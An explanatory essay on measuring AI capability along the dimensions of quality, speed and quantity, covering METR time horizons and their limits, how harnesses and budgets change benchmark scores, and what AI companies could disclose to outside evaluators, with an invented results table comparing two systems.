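Two well-known questions on the forecasting website Metaculus ask when general AI will arrive, and both include a Turing-type test. The question on "weakly general AI" requires one system to pass a test like the one for the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest held from 1991 to 2019. According to Temtsin and colleagues, a program could win silver by fooling half of the judges in a three-player game, and none ever did. The same system must also solve puzzles about ambiguous sentences, do well on a school mathematics exam and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*.

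The question on the first "general AI" has stricter criteria, including a two-hour Turing test in which witnesses and judges can exchange images and sound as well as text. The judges ask difficult questions to try to identify the machine. The system must also answer exam questions in many fields, write programs and assemble a model car.

Meeting the second set of conditions would be good evidence that a single system had broad, roughly human ability, because two hours with hostile judges come much closer to the test that Dennett defended. Forecasters would still not know what the system cost to run, how many copies its owner could afford, or whether it could do anything that skilled people can't.

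The date on which either question resolves may be a poor guide to when AI becomes powerful, because every condition has to be met first. An AI could take over most of a laboratory's research before its developer had a robot able to build the car, or before anyone had organised a two-hour test for a model trained to admit that it is an AI.

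## How can each dimension be measured?

A test isolates one dimension if it holds the other two fixed, or supplies so much of them that more would not change the result. Time horizons come closest to doing this for quality. Outsiders can measure the speed of any model they can rent, but they mostly depend on what companies publish to know how many copies are running. Many published scores mix the dimensions because they also depend on the model's harness and on how much time or money the testers allow.

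### What a time horizon measures

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that a model has an even chance of completing. OpenAI's o3 then had a horizon of about 110 minutes.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the organisation now calculates it. METR pays professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. A model then attempts each task six times, with tools and a limit on time and tokens. METR fits a curve to the results, using what Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes as a logistic regression on the logarithm of human time. In symbols:

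$$p(h) = \frac{1}{1 + (h/H)^{b}}$$

Here $p(h)$ is the predicted chance of success on a task that takes a person $h$ hours, $H$ is the 50% horizon, and $b$ is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting $p$ to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon:

$$H_{80} = H \times 4^{-1/b}$$

Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of eight hours. If $b$ is 1, its 80% horizon is two hours. If $b$ is 2, success falls off more sharply around the eight-hour mark, and the 80% horizon is four hours. If $b$ is 0.5, the 80% horizon is 30 minutes. Two models with the same 50% horizon can therefore differ eightfold in the length of task they complete 80% of the time. With $b$ at 1, the 99% horizon would be under five minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

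The difference between the 50% and 80% horizons is large in practice. METR put the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts its 80% horizon at about four hours, and the Forecasting Research Institute gives 3 hours and 6 minutes.

A time horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, so it leaves out the AI's speed. METR says that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they take fewer steps and often write a program in one go. METR doesn't publish exact times because they vary with the setup and the company running the model.

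The definition of a task also excludes quantity. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems don't make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people or copies of a model could each solve one. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones. METR also checks whether each model had enough tokens. The result is a fairly close measure of quality, at least for software, machine learning and cybersecurity.

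METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to other areas, including self-driving and operating a computer. Time horizons in these areas also grew exponentially, but from different levels, and METR expects horizons to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

Even within the suite, tasks of the same length aren't equally hard for an AI. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running more copies would help mainly on the tasks with mixed results, but this can't be inferred from the horizon alone.

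### Why are the longest horizons unreliable?

On 8 May 2026 METR added an early version of Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. METR needs tasks that a model fails about half the time to place the 50% point, and it has few that are long enough. In its January update, METR (2026) had 31 tasks of eight hours or more but had timed people on only five of them, so the other lengths are estimates.

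If all 31 tasks took people exactly eight hours and $b$ were 1, a model with a 16-hour horizon would complete about 21 of them, and a model with a 32-hour horizon about 25. Doubling the horizon would therefore add about four completed tasks, a difference that a few badly written tasks or wrong estimates could also produce.

The scale is also uneven lower down. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people 2 minutes are hardly easier for AI than tasks that take 30. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. A chart with equal steps for each doubling shows the two gains as the same size.

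METR has since added harder tasks, in an update published on 20 November by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, some of the new tasks would take people far longer than the old ones, and some are more open-ended. Some abilities were still improving exponentially. But when models designed new tests for AI systems, METR's staff considered none of the tests useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

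These judgement tasks are closer to strategic work than tasks a program can score, but they are slower and more expensive to use because people have to mark them.

### Horizons on real work

OpenAI has begun to publish success rates for its own researchers' requests to AI agents. According to *Research acceleration* (2026), in October agents completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

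The logistic curve also fits these figures if we take 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the typical task lengths in the two groups. It gives a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours and an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes. The slope $b$ is only about 0.66, so agents fail at many short tasks too. A fit to two points is crude, but Naam also gets an 80% horizon of 16 minutes, using more of the data and allowing for unclear requests and faulty tools. For similar data from Google, he gets about nine minutes.

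Naam compares these figures with estimates that others derive from benchmark scores. For current models, those estimates are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. He concludes that the well-known charts are wrong about real work.

Part of that gap comes from whom the AI is compared with. METR's professionals see each task for the first time, like a new employee or a freelancer, while OpenAI's researchers know their own projects. Naam mentions an estimate that an expert in the exact field could be up to ten times as fast. If the full tenfold difference applied, the gap with OpenAI's figure would shrink to about threefold. The rest could come from messier tasks, since METR found that agents do worse on these and that their performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole. The two kinds of horizon measure different things, so a forecaster who treats a benchmark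 horizon as the length of job an employer can hand over will expect too much of AI agents.

### One model, two scores

In the ARC-AGI-3 test, a system has to work out the rules of unfamiliar, game-like environments, all of which people can solve. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on the same day. The model scored 62.7% with a standard harness, which works the same way for every company's models, and 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the text a model keeps in view during a long run.

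Both harnesses ran the same model, so better training can't explain the 37-point gap. The standard score, which the foundation treats as like for like, is the right one for comparing Astra with a rival's model. The higher score is a better measure of what Astra's owner can do, because the owner can use the better harness. A comparison is misleading if it uses one company's score on its own harness and another company's score on the standard one.

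Results depend just as much on the budget. Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős set consists of 68 open problems, so a model that solves one has produced new mathematics. Astra solved two under a fixed limit of $300 or 72 hours per problem, and reportedly five across all attempts.

The success rate was 3% (two out of 68), but even one success matters on problems that were unsolved until then. The fixed limit also capped the cost of the whole test at $20,400, or about $10,000 for each problem solved. We can't calculate a similar cost for the figure of five unless somebody also reports every failed attempt and what it cost.

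The limit also favours some ways of working. At Astra's standard price of $50 per million output tokens, $300 buys 6 million tokens. At the 71 tokens per second that Artificial Analysis measured, one copy would write that many in less than 24 hours. A copy that writes without a break would therefore run out of money long before the 72 hours ended. The time limit would matter only if the copy spent most of those hours waiting for calculations to finish.

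More generous limits can also change which model comes first. The blogger thezvi notes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that Claude Fable 5.2 leads Artificial Analysis's index in its most expensive setting, but ties with its main competitors at 62 in a more moderate one. In most of the charts OpenAI published with GPT-6.2 Astra, Anthropic's and OpenAI's models had similar best scores, but OpenAI's reached any given score at a much lower price. OpenAI chose those charts, so they probably favor its models. Still, a curve of score against cost is more informative than its highest point. The same was true on AISI's simulated network, where some models were still improving when they reached the token limit.

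### Strange intelligence

OpenAI's figures also vary by type of work. Its agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. The agents would therefore seem nearly ready to work unsupervised or seem like poor assistants, depending on which of these tasks a test covered.

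Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue that we should expect this. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. People are good at one selection of goals and environments, and human abilities seem to belong together because we are used to them. An AI with a different structure and training will be good at a different selection, which they call "strange intelligence". It may be superhuman at one task and make a mistake on the next that almost no person would make.

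Chilson and Schwitzgebel's main evidence about mistakes comes from programs that label images. A change too small for people to notice can make such a program give a picture an absurd label. Critics have taken this as proof that the programs never learned what the objects were. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reply that people fall for optical illusions, and nobody concludes from this that people lack general intelligence. They also cite research suggesting that the programs respond consistently to real features of the picture that people can't see.

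Language models now score above the human average on IQ tests. In people, skill at such puzzles may go along with other abilities, but an AI can have this skill without the others, just as it can sound human in a Turing test without having much professional skill.

A single success or failure can't settle whether a system has general ability, but failures across many kinds of task are much stronger evidence against it. Chilson and Schwitzgebel go further and argue that any overall score would be arbitrary, because nothing settles how much each task should count. One formula might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, while another that is about equally plausible gives a very different number.

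There seems to be no single correct way to weight tasks when measuring intelligence in general, but people usually test an AI for a particular purpose, which determines the weights. A company that wants software repaired can weight each type of fault by how often it occurs. This works less well in a contest, where the opponent has some control over which tasks come up. A system that handles 95% of situations may lose every time if its rival can keep producing the other 5%, and extra copies with the same weakness won't help. To assess strategic capability, evaluators need to know a system's worst results as well as its average.

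GPT-6.2 Astra may have such a weakness. One commentator, thezvi, thinks it can solve extremely hard problems but has great trouble working out what its user wants, an impression based partly on users' reactions. A test made up of clearly stated problems would miss that kind of fault.

### What companies could report

Four figures would cover most of what capability scores leave out:

| Figure | What it measures | Who can check it now |
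|---|---|---|
| Copies running at once, and how many share a task | Quantity | The company and anyone it lets in |
| Tokens per second for one copy | Speed | Any customer |
| Time per finished task, with waiting listed separately | Speed and quality together | Any customer who can run the tasks |
| Cost per finished task, including failed attempts | How much work an owner can afford | Any customer, but only at list prices |

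Customers can't see the first figure, and they can't see the others either for models that a company uses only internally. Companies rarely publish the first figure, though Anthropic has reported a count of about 30,000 agents on one internal platform.

Spending is a poor measure of quantity. According to OpenAI, the median researcher there used agents worth $2,400 a day at list prices in October, and the heaviest tenth used at least $23,000. If all $2,400 went on output from GPT-6 Astra, it would buy 48 million tokens. That would keep about eight copies writing around the clock at the standard speed, or fewer than two in a fast mode with 2.5 times the speed at twice the price. Much of the money probably pays for text that the models read, so the true numbers differ from these. Spending also rises if agents waste tokens, so growth in spending doesn't show that more work gets done.

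Tadepalli complains that each leading developer publishes different statistics on how much AI speeds up its research, and that nobody knows whether these are the useful ones. In his model, the most valuable missing statistic is the rate at which AI becomes more efficient at a fixed set of tasks. Knowing it would resolve 45% of the uncertainty about whether AI progress can keep accelerating by itself, while knowing all the other inputs would resolve 24%. A company could provide much of this information by running the same tasks every few months and publishing the computation used per finished task. A time horizon can't replace this measurement, because a model may complete longer tasks while using far more computation on each.

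### Who can check?

Outside evaluators currently see only what a company lets them see. Before the release of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) had ten business days of access through the ordinary software interface and tested the model on five tasks. METR drafted the summary, which Anthropic could review and edit before METR approved the final text. Ten days is enough to run tasks and record token counts and times, but this kind of access doesn't show how many copies of the model the company runs for itself.

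A later study had much more access. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that AI development there was going very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), however, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers. METR was allowed to say where redactions affected its findings, so readers know that evidence is missing but can't judge it for themselves.

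Anthropic's reason is plausible for research methods. It is weaker for counts of copies, tokens and finished tasks, although rivals could use those to estimate how much computing power a company has. An auditor could verify the exact figures and publish only ranges. OpenAI says the law should require AI companies to track and publish signs that AI is speeding up its own development. Mother Jones reports that each company currently decides what access groups like METR get.

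### An invented results table

Suppose evaluators give two AI systems the same 100 hard problems and the same harness. System A writes 50 tokens per second and system B writes 200. Both cost $50 per million tokens, so an hour of continuous writing costs $9 for a copy of A and $36 for a copy of B. When several copies work on a problem, it counts as solved if an automatic check confirms any copy's answer.

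Each row after the first changes one condition:

| Test | Time per problem | Copies | Spending limit per problem | A solves | B solves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 hour | 1 | $1,000 | 30 | 45 |
| More time | 20 hours | 1 | $1,000 | 70 | 55 |
| More copies | 1 hour | 20 | $1,000 | 40 | 54 |
| Less money | 1 hour | 1 | $9 | 30 | 28 |

If the evaluators published only the first row, B would look 50% better than A. The last row shows that B's lead depends on writing four times as much in the hour. With $9 each, both systems write 180,000 tokens per problem, and the remaining difference of two problems could easily be chance.

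With 20 hours, A overtakes B and solves 15 more problems. A can evidently do things that B can't, but it needs more than an hour to do them. This row is the best evidence about quality, and it would be better evidence if the evaluators kept extending the time until both scores stopped rising.

The middle two rows cost the same, since 20 copies running for one hour write as much as one copy running for 20 hours. B does about equally well either way, probably because its gains come from making more attempts, which copies can do in parallel. A gains 40 problems from extra time and only 10 from extra copies, so it must be building on its own earlier work. Buying thousands of chips to run more copies of A would therefore bring disappointing gains.

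A defender who has one hour to stop an attack should therefore choose B, and a laboratory that can wait until tomorrow should choose A. A customer with thousands of routine problems and little money could use either, because each solved problem costs about $30 with A and $32 with B at $9 per attempt.

Even this table doesn't show which kinds of problems A and B solve. Suppose half the problems are about programming and half about planning. In the 20-hour test, A might solve 48 programming problems and 22 planning problems, while B solves 25 and 30. A would still have the higher total, 70 to 55, but someone who needed a planner should choose B.
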